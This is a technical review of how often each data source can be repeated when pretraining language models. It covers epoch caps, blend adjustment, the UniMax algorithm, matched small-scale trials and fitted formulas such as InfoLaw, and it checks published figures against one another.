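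The two goals, low loss and little memorisation, conflict most clearly as models grow. Li and colleagues found that when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, the number of passes that minimises loss stays about the same or rises slightly with model size. But larger models need fewer exposures to a text before it can be extracted from them. A cap tuned on a small model could therefore still give a much larger model a good loss while allowing it to recite text that the small model could not.

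These thresholds come from isolated passages in a corpus of mostly new text. Repeating an entire source may lead to less recitation, because billions of repeated tokens compete for the same capacity in a way that a few planted books do not. Hernandez and colleagues explained the damage peak similarly. None of the planted-text experiments measured extraction after a few passes over a source of billions of tokens.

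Duplicates can also expose a model to a document more often than an epoch cap intends, because the cap limits passes over a source, while a private email or news article may occur in several sources or many times in one. Developers who want to limit extraction need to count exposures per document across the whole blend and test the finished model with prompts from its most repeated text. For text that must never appear in the output, removal before training is safer than any epoch cap, because even one exposure may be too many. Xu and colleagues cite work in which researchers slightly altered a model's parameters and recovered complex sequences it had seen only once.

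## How is an epoch cap chosen for each source, and how does the blend change to respect it?

Developers choose an epoch cap either by training models with several epoch counts and comparing their benchmark scores, or by using a published figure. Most of the caps and epoch counts disclosed since 2025 are between two and eight. A cap limits how many tokens a source can supply, so once a source reaches its cap, its share of the blend must shrink as the token budget grows. When NVIDIA researchers made such an adjustment, their model's average benchmark score rose by 1.2 points. Their experiments support limiting repetition but don't establish the exact caps.

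### NVIDIA's two-phase experiments

In *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA prepared for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. To reduce the cost of testing, they trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. They also kept only a fifteenth of every source, so each source was repeated as often as it would be in the full run, though this doesn't guarantee that the results carry over to that scale. The reduced pool held about 666 billion unique tokens, so a test run averaged 1.5 passes over it.

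Each run had two phases. The first used mostly web pages. The second took up the last 30% of training in most tests. It contained far more mathematics and added "task data", meaning questions and instructions with answers, which developers usually save for fine-tuning. Switching to the second blend raised the average benchmark score from 48.40 to 52.28.

The researchers then varied the number of passes over the mathematics data and over the task data. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics. The two rows with eight passes describe the same run.

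| Source varied | Passes | MMLU | Reasoning | GSM8K | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 51.49 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 51.92 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 52.28 |
| Mathematics | 12 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 51.63 |
| Task data | 1 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 49.84 |
| Task data | 4 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 40.2 | 35.3 | 51.53 |
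| Task data | 8 | 56.6 | 60.2 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 52.28 |
| Task data | 12 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 51.93 |

Feng and colleagues recommend eight passes for both. For mathematics, that choice depends on the coding score, the only one that clearly peaks at eight. The GSM8K score is almost the same at four, eight and twelve passes, and the MMLU and reasoning scores fall slightly with each increase.

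The researchers recommend six passes over the best web pages. They kept the total share of web text fixed and varied how often the model saw the pages that a classifier had rated highest. MMLU scores rose until the sixth pass. Each extra pass replaced weaker web pages, so the test compared repeating good pages with using new, weaker ones, and it used only one benchmark. The published dataset sizes also don't fit this experiment. The highest-rated pages make up 36% of the web text, or about 150 billion tokens after the reduction, so six passes would fill about 900 billion of the run's 1 trillion tokens. The researchers probably used a smaller set of good pages for this test.

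### The epoch-adjusted blend

Feng and colleagues next extended the run to 1.7 trillion tokens without adding any text, which raised every epoch count by 70%. With two phases, the number of passes over a source is

passes = (0.7 × phase-one share + 0.3 × phase-two share) × D / U

Mathematics made up 2.9% of phase one and 24% of phase two, or 9.2% of the whole run. This amounts to about 8.6 passes over the 10.8 billion unique mathematics tokens in a run of 1 trillion tokens, and 14.6 in a run of 1.7 trillion. To reduce this repetition, the researchers designed a new blend for phase two. The table applies the formula to the published shares.

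| Source | Unique tokens | Phase-one share | Phase-two share, old | Phase-two share, adjusted | Passes at 1T | Passes at 1.7T, old | Passes at 1.7T, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best web pages | 150 billion | 33.6% | 31% | 49% | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Code | 51 billion | 20% | 20% | 12% | 3.9 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Mathematics | 10.8 billion | 2.9% | 24% | 14.4% | 8.6 | 14.6 | 10.0 |
| Wikipedia | 1.1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
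| Task data | 0.44 billion | 0 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 8.9 | 15.1 | 9.3 |

The researchers multiplied the phase-two shares of code, mathematics, Wikipedia and task data by about 0.6. Because the run was 1.7 times as long, this kept the number of phase-two tokens from each of these sources nearly constant. Almost all of the freed share went to the best web pages, which were still below their cap of six passes.

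They describe the new blend as keeping sources such as mathematics and task data to eight passes, but the published shares give 10.0 passes for mathematics and 9.3 for task data. Most of the excess for mathematics comes from phase one, whose blend they left unchanged. In the longer run, phase one alone makes 3.2 passes over the mathematics, up from 1.9. Keeping mathematics to eight passes over the whole run would have required a phase-two share of about 10%.

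| Run | MMLU | Reasoning | GSM8K | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens, old blend | 56.6 | 60.2 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 52.28 |
| 1.7 trillion, old blend | 58.6 | 60.9 | 42.2 | 37.6 | 53.28 |
| 1.7 trillion, adjusted blend | 59.9 | 61.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 54.45 |

(For the second run, one of the paper's tables gives an MMLU score of 56.6 and another gives 58.6. Only the higher figure is consistent with the published average.)

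Training for longer improved the average by 1.0 point even though it meant 14.6 passes over the mathematics data, so exceeding the cap was better than stopping early. Adjusting the blend added another 1.2 points. The GSM8K score also rose, although the adjusted run contained almost a third less mathematics.

### How firm are these caps?

Scores at neighbouring epoch counts mostly differ by less than one point, and each score seems to come from a single run. Other results in the same paper suggest how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the cap. Four phase-two blends with the same 24% share of mathematics, tested after the same first phase, had average scores from 51.78 to 52.28. That 0.5-point range is nearly as large as the 0.65-point drop from eight to twelve passes over mathematics.

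The gain from the adjusted blend is larger, but about half of the 1.2 points comes from HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, and HumanEval+, which checks solutions to the same problems more strictly. The model trained on the adjusted blend solved 61 HumanEval problems, compared with 51 for the other model, but did slightly worse on MBPP, another coding test. The adjusted blend also changed the shares of several sources, so the gain could come from the extra web text as much as from fewer passes over mathematics.

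In a test of different lengths for the second phase, a run that exceeded both caps scored better. The table shows the average score for each length, along with the number of passes calculated from the published shares.

| Length of phase two | Passes over mathematics | Passes over task data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 4.7 | 3.0 | 50.48 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 51.58 |
| 30% | 8.6 | 8.9 | 52.28 |
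| 40% | 10.5 | 11.8 | 52.86 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 14.8 | 51.96 |

Feng and colleagues recommend a 40% second phase and a cap of eight passes, but a 40% phase with their best blend implies about 10.5 passes over mathematics. The cap of eight comes from runs with a 30% phase, and the best count may differ when the phase is longer. Some of their smaller tests also suggest that the best count may not always be eight. In runs with a 10% second phase, 20 passes over FLAN, a large collection of task data, gave an average of 47.98, and ten gave 47.89.

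An earlier study, *Does your data spark joy?* (2024), found that a shorter final phase worked best. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and gave small specialised sources a larger share in a final phase, testing lengths from 5% to 30% of training. Phases of 10% to 20% gave the best balance between general language ability and the targeted benchmarks. The two studies used different sources and blends, so the same phase length can mean very different epoch counts, and a developer who copies the length should recalculate them.

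Feng and colleagues also trained a 25-billion-parameter model on the original blend, to check whether a larger model would overfit the repeated sources. Its validation loss fell throughout the run, and they concluded there was no overfitting. But the overall loss can fall while the loss on one source rises. If mathematics made up 9% of the validation text, a 0.05 rise in the mathematics loss would add only 0.0045 to the total, and a small improvement on web pages would cancel it. Ruling out overfitting requires measuring the loss on a separate held-out set for each repeated source.

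Giving good sources more weight matters far more than choosing between eight and twelve passes. Sampling every source in proportion to its size gave an average score of only 45.17. A blend designed around quality and epoch counts scored about six points higher, even when the researchers shuffled its data instead of training in two phases.

### From a cap to a blend

The adjustment can be written as a general procedure. For a source with U unique tokens and a run of D tokens, the largest share that respects the cap is

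largest share = cap × U / D

The developer starts with the shares that would be ideal if text were unlimited, then reduces the share of any source that would exceed its epoch cap. The freed share goes to sources still below their caps. This can push another source over its cap, so the developer repeats the step until every source is within its cap.

Suppose a developer wants a blend of 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% mathematics (invented numbers), and redistributes any tokens freed by a cap in proportion to the original shares.

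| Source | Unique tokens | Cap | Wanted share | Passes at 1T | Passes at 4T, same blend | Adjusted share at 4T | Passes at 4T, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 5 trillion | 4 | 70% | 0.14 | 0.56 | 75% | 0.6 |
| Code | 210 billion | 4 | 20% | 0.95 | 3.8 | 21% | 4 |
| Mathematics | 20 billion | 8 | 10% | 5 | 20 | 4% | 8 |

At 1 trillion tokens, every source is below its cap and the blend needs no change. At 4 trillion, the same blend would make 20 passes over the mathematics. Capping the mathematics at eight passes limits it to 160 billion tokens, or 4% of the run, and frees 6% of the run for the other sources. Dividing that 6% among them in proportion to their shares would raise code to 21.3%, or 4.06 passes, just over its cap of four. Code therefore stops at 21%, and the web pages take the rest.

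In an even longer run, the mathematics would still supply 160 billion tokens, so its share would keep falling, to 2% at 8 trillion tokens. A cap can therefore work against the reason for repeating a source, which was to keep its share up. If the share becomes too small, the developer has to raise the cap, find more text or move the source to a late phase of training, where it can make up more of the blend.

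The caps also limit the total length of the run to the sum of cap × U over all sources. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) describes a small English model whose planned training run was close to this limit. Its developers had 16.93 billion unique tokens from ten sources and capped each source at four passes, so they could train on at most 67.7 billion tokens. They planned for 59.9 billion. Most of the text therefore has to be repeated nearly four times, whatever shares the developers would prefer, and the blend ends up close to the natural proportions of the sources.

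Their smallest source, about 400,000 tokens of everyday conversation, shows why a cap is still useful. Making it 2% of the run would take 1.2 billion tokens, or about 3,000 passes through the source. With a cap of four epochs, it supplies 1.6 million tokens, less than 0.003% of the run.

The procedure doesn't determine where the freed share should go. NVIDIA's researchers gave it to their best web pages. *Daedalus-150M* spread it across all the sources that were still below their caps. These choices can matter as much as the cap, because the harm from lowering a source's share depends on what replaces it.

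### An earlier algorithm for languages

Developers of multilingual models met this problem earlier, because some languages have thousands of times more text than others. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, describe mC4, a web corpus with over 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. The usual remedy was temperature sampling, which sets a language's share in proportion to

size^(1/τ)

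At a temperature τ of 1, each language's share of training matches its share of the available text. Higher values make the shares more equal. At the common setting of 3.33, English gets only about 31 times as much training as Yoruba, so the model makes roughly 3,000 times as many passes over the Yoruba text as over the English. In a trillion-token run, it repeats the smallest languages more than 100 times. A single temperature controls both the balance between large languages and the repetition of small ones, and there may be no setting that suits both.

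UniMax replaces the temperature with an explicit cap of N passes over each language's data and otherwise divides the budget evenly. The algorithm goes through the languages from smallest to largest. For each one, it divides the remaining budget by the number of languages left. The language gets that share unless it would exceed N passes over its data, in which case it gets exactly N passes.

An even split of a 300-billion-character budget across three languages would give each 100 billion. If the languages have 5, 20 and 1,000 billion characters and the cap is four passes, the smallest can supply only 20 billion. That leaves 280 billion, or 140 billion for each of the other two. The second can supply only 80 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 200 billion.

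The algorithm needs only one pass through the list because it starts with the smallest language. Once a language has enough text for an even split, all larger languages do too. The same shortcut works for a blend with unequal shares and caps if the developer sorts the sources by cap × U divided by the wanted share. In the example with web pages, code and mathematics, the order is mathematics, code, then web pages, and the resulting blend is the same.

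Chung and colleagues tested UniMax on T5-type models with up to 13 billion parameters. With a sampling temperature of 3.33, overfitting on Yoruba increased with model size. Held-out loss showed no obvious overfitting in the smallest of three models, weak overfitting in the middle one and conspicuous overfitting in the largest. The smallest model also overfitted when trained for four times as long. Models trained with UniMax showed no sign of overfitting in either case.

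On a question-answering test covering nine languages, UniMax scored 83.1 in the longer run, compared with 82.8 for a temperature of 3.33 and 81.2 for a temperature of 1. Changing the cap made little difference. In shorter runs, UniMax scored 82.2 with no repetition, 81.5 with a cap of five and 81.8 with a cap of ten. Chung and colleagues expect the best cap to depend on the budget, because a long run without repetition would contain almost nothing from the smallest languages.

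Cutting the largest source's share of training reduced performance on it surprisingly little. At the largest model size, English made up 47.7% of training when languages were sampled in proportion to their data and about 1% under UniMax, yet English performance differed by only 1%. Chung and colleagues attribute this to what the model learns from other languages. Mathematics or code may not benefit from other sources in the same way. An even split also makes sense only when every source deserves equal weight, which is reasonable for languages but not for sources of unequal quality.

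### Caps inside the search for a blend

Reducing an ideal blend until it fits the caps is simple, but the result may not be the best blend the caps allow. *Olmo 3* instead built the caps into its search for a blend. It trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, using a different blend for every model and about five models for each source or topic. It then fitted formulas to the results to predict a blend's error on each benchmark task, and searched for the blend with the lowest predicted average error, allowing only blends that would repeat no source more than about four to seven times in the full 6-trillion-token run.

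With this method, the other shares can adjust to the cap. If mathematics reaches its cap, the search can give more weight to whichever source best makes up for it, such as scientific papers. The caps have to be set by other means. A 3-billion-token run would cover less than a tenth of FineMath, so the small models cannot be used to measure any harm from repeating it. Without a cap, the formulas would count every further token of mathematics as new.

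This search sets the share of each topic, but within a topic some web pages are better than others. The developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 equal bands by classifier score. For each topic, they then chose a curve that gives the number of copies, f, of a page at quality percentile x:

f(x) = C × (x − a)^p × e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a, and 0 for x < a

They set a to 0.40, which discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages. A program searches for values of C, p and λ that meet two conditions. The average of f over the whole topic must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and the average of f over the top 5% of pages must not exceed seven.

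Suppose a developer wants as many tokens from a topic as it contains, so the average must be one. With λ = 0, the steepest curve that meets the conditions has p of about 3.95 and gives these values:

| Quality percentile | Average copies |
|---|---|
| 95 to 100 | 7.0 |
| 90 to 95 | 4.9 |
| 80 to 90 | 2.7 |
| 60 to 80 | 0.65 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.02 |
| Below 40 | 0 |

The developers removed duplicates before applying the curve, so that the number of copies would be close to the number they intended.

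Using both the quality curves and the topic shares, the developers reached an average benchmark error of 0.84 bits per byte, compared with 0.88 using either alone. They describe the limit of seven as "empirically determined", but the published comparisons test the scheme as a whole, so they don't show whether a limit of five or ten would have been worse.

### What developers disclose

The table lists caps and epoch counts that developers published in 2025 and 2026. Two of its sources are new to this report. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on about 27 trillion tokens. *LAMB* (2026) presents a language model for Latin.

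| Source | Text | Passes | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Common Pile v0.1 | Smaller sources | 6 | planned |
| *Olmo 3* | Best web pages | 7 | cap |
| *Olmo 3* | Any source or topic | about 4 to 7 | cap |
| *Olmo 3* | Mathematics; code | 4.5; 3.0 | calculated from the blend |
| Droste and colleagues | High-quality and synthetic web pages | 2 to 6 | planned, first phase |
| Droste and colleagues | Medium-quality web pages | 0 | planned, first phase |
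| Droste and colleagues | Curated code; mathematics | 3; 4 | planned, first phase |
| Droste and colleagues | Specialised synthetic text | 5 | planned, first phase |
| Droste and colleagues | Best German web pages | 8.4 | planned, first phase |
| *Loop the Loopies!* | Whole first-stage corpus | 4 | planned |
| *Daedalus-150M* | Every source | 4 | cap |
| *LAMB* | Whole corpus | about 5 | planned |

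The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers did not all arrive at them independently. *Daedalus-150M* takes its cap directly from the four-epoch result of 2023, and *Olmo 3* also cites that work as a reason to avoid heavy repetition. The highest count is for German, because Droste and colleagues wanted German to make up more of the run than its supply of good web pages would normally allow. They repeated those pages and also used translated and synthetic text.

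The planned epoch counts for Soofi S also differ from the actual ones. The plan for the first phase was about 23 trillion tokens, including repeats, but training used only about 20 trillion. If every source was reduced by the same proportion, the model was trained on the best German pages about 7.3 times instead of 8.4, and on the mathematics about 3.5 times instead of 4. These figures are approximate because the token counts for the sources come from several tokenisers.

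Passes over a source add up across training stages. In the second phase of Soofi S, Droste and colleagues reduced most repeated sources to a single pass or replaced them with new text, including a newer collection of German web pages. The curated code stayed in the blend, so the model made one more pass over it after about 2.6 in the first phase. A developer who checks each phase separately can miss the total, as happened with the mathematics in NVIDIA's adjusted blend.

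Extra copies within a corpus have a similar effect. *LAMB* gave documents with an unusually high share of recognised Latin words a 30% chance of being written twice in its corpus. Over five epochs, the model trains on a doubled document ten times.

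## Can small experiments predict the right number of epochs for a large run?

Small experiments can give a rough estimate if they repeat the scarce source as often as the full run will. Trials that only shorten the training can be badly wrong. Reducing the data along with the training length helps, but in the main test of this method, every trial on a sixteenth of the data underestimated the right number of epochs. Shrinking the model as well seems to give a closer estimate.

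### Why a short trial misleads

A short trial repeats a scarce source fewer times than the full run would at the same share of the blend, so it makes a large share look safer than it is.

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on a mix of one scarce source and web text that never ran out. The scarce source was either WikiText, which has 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. The full runs used about 3.8 billion tokens. For each model and budget, they varied the scarce source's share, mostly in steps of 5 percentage points, to find the share that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from that source.

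In the full run, the 1.17-billion-parameter model did best with 15% WikiText, or 4.8 passes. In a run a sixteenth as long, a 15% share covers less than a third of WikiText. With so little repetition, the short run did best with 100% WikiText, which would mean 32 passes in the full run.

### Matching the number of passes

The remedy is to shrink the sources along with the budget. For a source with share h, dividing both the token budget D and the unique tokens U by S gives

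passes = h × (D/S) / (U/S) = h × D/U

The factor S cancels, so at any given share the small trial makes as many passes as the full run. This holds for any number of sources, as long as the developer reduces every repeated source by the same factor.

The table shows the best WikiText share for the 1.17-billion-parameter model at each budget, with the passes it implies.

| Training tokens | All of WikiText available | WikiText reduced in proportion |
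|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% (2.0 passes) | 5% (1.6 passes) |
| 468 million | 70% (2.8) | 5% (1.6) |
| 935 million | 30% (2.4) | 15% (4.8) |
| 1.87 billion | 30% (4.8) | 15% (4.8) |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% (4.8) | 15% (4.8) |

Zhou and colleagues measure the error as the difference between the predicted and the best share. When the prediction came from one trial at a sixteenth of the tokens, the error for this model was 0.85 without matching and 0.10 with it. For PubMed, the errors were 0.70 and 0.15. The next table gives the WikiText results for all five models.

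| Parameters | Error, short trial | Error, matched trial | Passes suggested by matched trial | Best passes in full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 | 6.4 | 24 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

(For the 757-million-parameter model, one of the paper's tables gives a best share of 15% and another gives 20%, which would double the error of the matched trial.)

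Matching made the prediction worse for the smallest model, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model larger than 30 million parameters. This may be the wrong conclusion, because the last two columns show that the matched trial underestimated the best number of passes at every size, by about the same proportion for the largest model as for the smallest. The errors in share look small for large models mainly because their best shares are small. The short trial did well at 30 million parameters only because its estimate was 100% WikiText and the best share happened to be 75%.

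An error of 10 percentage points in the share can still raise the loss substantially. In the full run of the 1.17-billion-parameter model, using 10% WikiText instead of 15% raised the loss by 0.08, and the share predicted from the matched trial was even lower, at 5%.

### How much does matching save?

Most of the 0.85 error comes from copying the share from the short trial. If a developer instead copied the trial's two passes, the share in the full run would be 6% and the error only 0.09. That small error is partly luck, since two passes were the most that such a short run could make over WikiText.

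A fairer alternative is to run unmatched trials at several budgets and extrapolate the best number of passes. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, using two budgets reduced the error to 0.09 for WikiText and 0.13 for PubMed, about the same as with one matched trial. The two unmatched trials together use 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with 6% for the matched one. A sweep multiplies both figures by the number of shares tested. Matching therefore uses about two thirds fewer tokens.

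With three or four budgets, the unmatched extrapolation became more accurate than the matched one at this size. Its errors on WikiText were 0.05 and 0.01, compared with 0.22 and 0.11 for the matched extrapolation. But four budgets use 94% as many tokens as the full run, so there is little reason to predict its result.

The best shares are somewhat uncertain. In the full-length sweeps of the largest model, loss at a 25% share was 0.12 to 0.20 higher than at either neighbouring share, for both WikiText and PubMed. When Zhou and colleagues reran ten configurations with three random seeds each, the loss varied by less than 0.01, so chance does not explain the higher loss at 25%. Something other than the share also affects these losses, and it could shift the apparent optimum by one or more steps between tested shares.

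The 5-point steps are also coarse when the source is small. One step here equals 1.6 passes, but it would equal 50 if the source held a thousandth of the token budget. A developer with such a source should vary the number of passes directly and calculate the shares from that number.

### Two scarce sources at once

Zhou and colleagues also mixed both WikiText and PubMed with web text and averaged the loss on the two scarce sources. One matched trial was no longer enough to predict the best mixture. For the 757-million-parameter model, the mixture predicted from one trial had 7.5% of each source, or 2.4 passes, and a loss of 2.85. The best mixture in the full run had 17.5% of each, or 5.6 passes, and a loss of 2.77. Extrapolating from two matched trials correctly predicted this mixture. For the 124-million-parameter model, the mixture predicted from two trials had a loss within 0.011 of the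 best, and four trials reduced the gap to within 0.001.

Choosing each scarce source's share separately, using the best share from its own full-length experiment, also worked well for the larger model. It gave a loss of 2.775, compared with 2.770 for the best mixture, so the two sources seem to have had little effect on each other's best number of passes. At 124 million parameters, the gap was larger (2.943 compared with 2.918).

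### What matching leaves out

A matched trial with the full-size model keeps the number of passes the same but reduces the amount of unique text per parameter. With a sixteenth of the data, the 1.17-billion-parameter model has 0.006 unique WikiText tokens per parameter instead of 0.1. For Chai and Xiong, the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter, and this ratio is 16 times higher in the trial than in the full run.

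Chai and Xiong's half-value epoch count roughly halves when the budget is cut 16-fold, which also suggests that small experiments underestimate the right number of epochs. In trials by Zhou and colleagues, the suggested number of passes was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 4 for WikiText and 2 to 4 for PubMed. The two results agree only approximately, because Chai and Xiong repeated whole corpora and most of these trials had fewer tokens per parameter than their experiments covered.

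A matched trial is therefore more likely to underuse a scarce source than to overfit it. Running the trial at two or more reduction factors can reveal the trend, but extrapolating from a few coarse measurements can overshoot, as the error of 0.22 above shows.

### How developers have used matched trials

Developers used matched trials before anyone had tested them systematically. Zhou and colleagues credit the method to *MiniMax-01*, published in January 2025, but NVIDIA researchers had described the same reduction a month earlier in *Maximize Your Data's Potential*.

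MiniMax scaled a training run of more than 11 trillion tokens down to trials of 40 billion, using small models with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion were active for any one token. *MiniMax-01* reports that trials agreed better with much larger runs when they repeated data as often as the full run would, because the value of repeated data changes during training. The paper gives no figures for the improvement.

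NVIDIA's researchers provide more detailed evidence. They chose a blend in trials on reduced data, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model design for 15 trillion tokens on the full data, with the same epoch counts.

| Run | MMLU | Reasoning | GSM8K | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens, reduced data | 56.3 | 60.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 52.86 |
| 15 trillion tokens, full data | 70.3 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 46.4 | 59.84 |

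The researchers take this as evidence that blends designed at the smaller scale carry over to the larger one. But they report no results for other blends at 15 trillion tokens. Almost any reasonable blend should score higher with 15 times as much unique text and training, so the improvement doesn't show that the chosen blend was still the best, or that eight was still the right number of passes over the mathematics data. The result does rule out a serious failure at the larger scale.

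Testing the transfer would require training at least two blends at both scales to see whether they rank the same way. Scores were also close at the smaller scale, where the ten combinations of first- and second-phase blends averaged between 51.65 and 52.28. The run with 25 billion parameters has the same limitation, because the researchers trained only one blend at that size.

### Shrinking the model as well

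Li and colleagues propose reducing the model and the data together. The developer trains a smaller model with the same number of training tokens per parameter as the planned run. They try different numbers of passes over the specialised source and fill the rest of the budget with fresh web text. The highest number of passes that does not cause overfitting is a conservative estimate for the larger model.

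If the source shrinks in the same proportion as the model, unique tokens per parameter also stay the same. A trial that trains a quarter-size model on a quarter of the tokens needs only a sixteenth of the compute.

Li and colleagues also suggest that a small experiment need not match the full run's ratio of source size to training budget, because the best number of passes hardly changed when they varied this ratio from 2.5% to 10%. Many scarce sources make up less than 2.5% of the budget, so matching the planned run's ratio is safer.

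The estimate is conservative only if larger models tolerate at least as many epochs. They did in these experiments, but the margin may be small, because Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs barely changed when unique data grew with the model. A developer can check the trend by running the trial at two model sizes.

The small run also needs the same learning rate schedule as the large one. In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with schedules that began lowering it at the start of training or after 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. The earlier the decay began, the fewer passes it took before the loss rose, and the constant rate allowed the most. They suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the rate is low. Their main experiments kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, so their published epoch counts, like those from a constant-rate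 trial, may be too high for a full run that lowers it.

They also repeated only one source per run, and they have no formula for how much the best count changes with scale.

### A formula fitted to small runs

Liu and colleagues have such a formula for web text of different quality levels. They ranked web pages by quality and divided them into six levels, starting with the top 5% and the next 15%. They trained models of nine sizes, from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with each size trained on three blends.

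For each of these 27 runs, they cut the source corpus to the length of the run. The number of passes over a level is then that level's share of the blend divided by its share of the corpus. A blend that takes 80% of its tokens from the top 5% makes 16 passes over them at every model size. The other two blends make 9.6 and 4.8 passes.

The formula, InfoLaw, adds up the information from all levels, each of which contributes f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K)) as before, and converts the total into a loss:

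loss = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441)

The fitted information density, f, was e^(−0.922d), where d is 0 for the best level, 1 for the next and so on. Each level therefore has about 40% of the density of the one above. The rate at which repeats lose value, λ, is 0.140 × ln N + 0.018, where N here is the compute used per token. Repeats therefore lose value faster for larger models, but the log K terms slow this loss in longer runs. Without those terms, the formula predicted better results for large models trained on many tokens than they achieved.

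InfoLaw measures loss on five benchmarks. Its predictions were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most for unseen blends and models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens. An ordinary power law fitted to the same small runs underestimated the loss of large models.

These errors are larger than they seem, because the loss responds weakly to information. Doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%, so an error of 0.96% in the loss corresponds to misjudging the information by about 24%. The predictions are accurate enough to discard poor blends, but not to rank similar ones, which is necessary for choosing a blend. On 25 new blends for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, so the predictions account for about 58% of the variation.

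Liu and colleagues used the formula to recommend blends for a 500-billion-token corpus. The table converts their shares into passes over the top 5%.

| Training tokens | Share of top 5%, 7-billion model | Passes, 7-billion model | Passes, 1.2-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| 500 billion | 50% | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| 800 billion | 44% | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| 1 trillion | 40% | 15.8 | 19.8 |

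They describe the falling share as a shift from quality towards diversity in longer runs. But the recommended number of passes over the best pages still more than doubles. According to this formula, keeping the same share in a longer run would repeat the best pages too often, and keeping the same number of passes would repeat them too little.

These recommendations are predictions, and the researchers tested a recommended blend only for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The search also prevented any level from having a larger share than the level above it. In the longer runs, the top two levels have almost equal shares, which suggests that this rule determined the result as much as the formula did.

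The formula is also less certain when the number of tokens per parameter changes. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 640 billion tokens instead of 106 billion, the results followed a separate, nearly parallel curve. They have no theoretical explanation for the shift. Shares chosen with the mixture law for one scarce source and fresh web text were also less reliable for new model sizes.

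### What each method holds fixed

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens, 10% of them from a source with 40 billion unique tokens (invented numbers). Each trial in the table uses a sixteenth of the full run's compute.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Unique tokens in the source | Passes at a 10% share | Training tokens per parameter | Unique source tokens per parameter |
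|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 8 billion | 1.6 trillion | 40 billion | 4 | 200 | 5 |
| Short trial | 8 billion | 100 billion | 40 billion | 0.25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Matched trial, same model | 8 billion | 100 billion | 2.5 billion | 4 | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| Matched trial, smaller model | 2 billion | 400 billion | 10 billion | 4 | 200 | 5 |

Zhou and colleagues used the third design, as did NVIDIA. Li and colleagues recommend the fourth, and the runs behind InfoLaw approximate it, with slightly fewer tokens per parameter for larger models. The fourth design changes only the scale, but small models may score too low on mathematics or coding benchmarks to reveal any difference, so the developer may have to rely on loss. NVIDIA used the full-size model, so it could compare benchmark scores directly.

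Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two designs, but their results allow a rough comparison. Some of their small models, trained on reduced data, had nearly as many tokens per parameter as a larger model in its full run. Each cell gives the best share for WikiText, then for PubMed.

| Model in the full run | Best shares in the full run | Same model, a sixteenth of the data | Smaller model, similar tokens per parameter |
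|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17 billion | 15%, 20% | 5%, 5% | 15%, 15% (345 million) |
| 1.17 billion | 15%, 20% | 5%, 5% | 15%, 15% (124 million) |
| 757 million | 15%, 20% | 10%, 10% | 15%, 15% (345 million) |
| 124 million | 35%, 35% | 15%, 15% | 40%, 45% (30 million) |

The smaller models came closer in every row for both PubMed and WikiText. In the second row, the smaller model's trial used about 1% of the full run's compute, compared with 6% for the trial that used the same model as the full run. These are single runs with coarse steps, and the full runs of the two largest models had only 3 to 5 tokens per parameter. A smaller model's estimate can also be too high. In the last row, the 30-million-parameter model did best with 12.8 passes over WikiText and 14.4 over PubMed, while the 124-million-parameter model did best with 11.2 over each.

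## What allows a source to be repeated more often?

Stronger weight decay is the best-supported way to get more out of repeated text, and it adds no compute to a training step. Averaging several models lowers the loss further but multiplies the compute needed for training. Other methods change the order of the repeats, the form of the text, or the model itself. Several of these help mainly when the data is repeated so many times that an ordinary model would overfit.

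### How weight decay works

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, a parameter w changes as follows:

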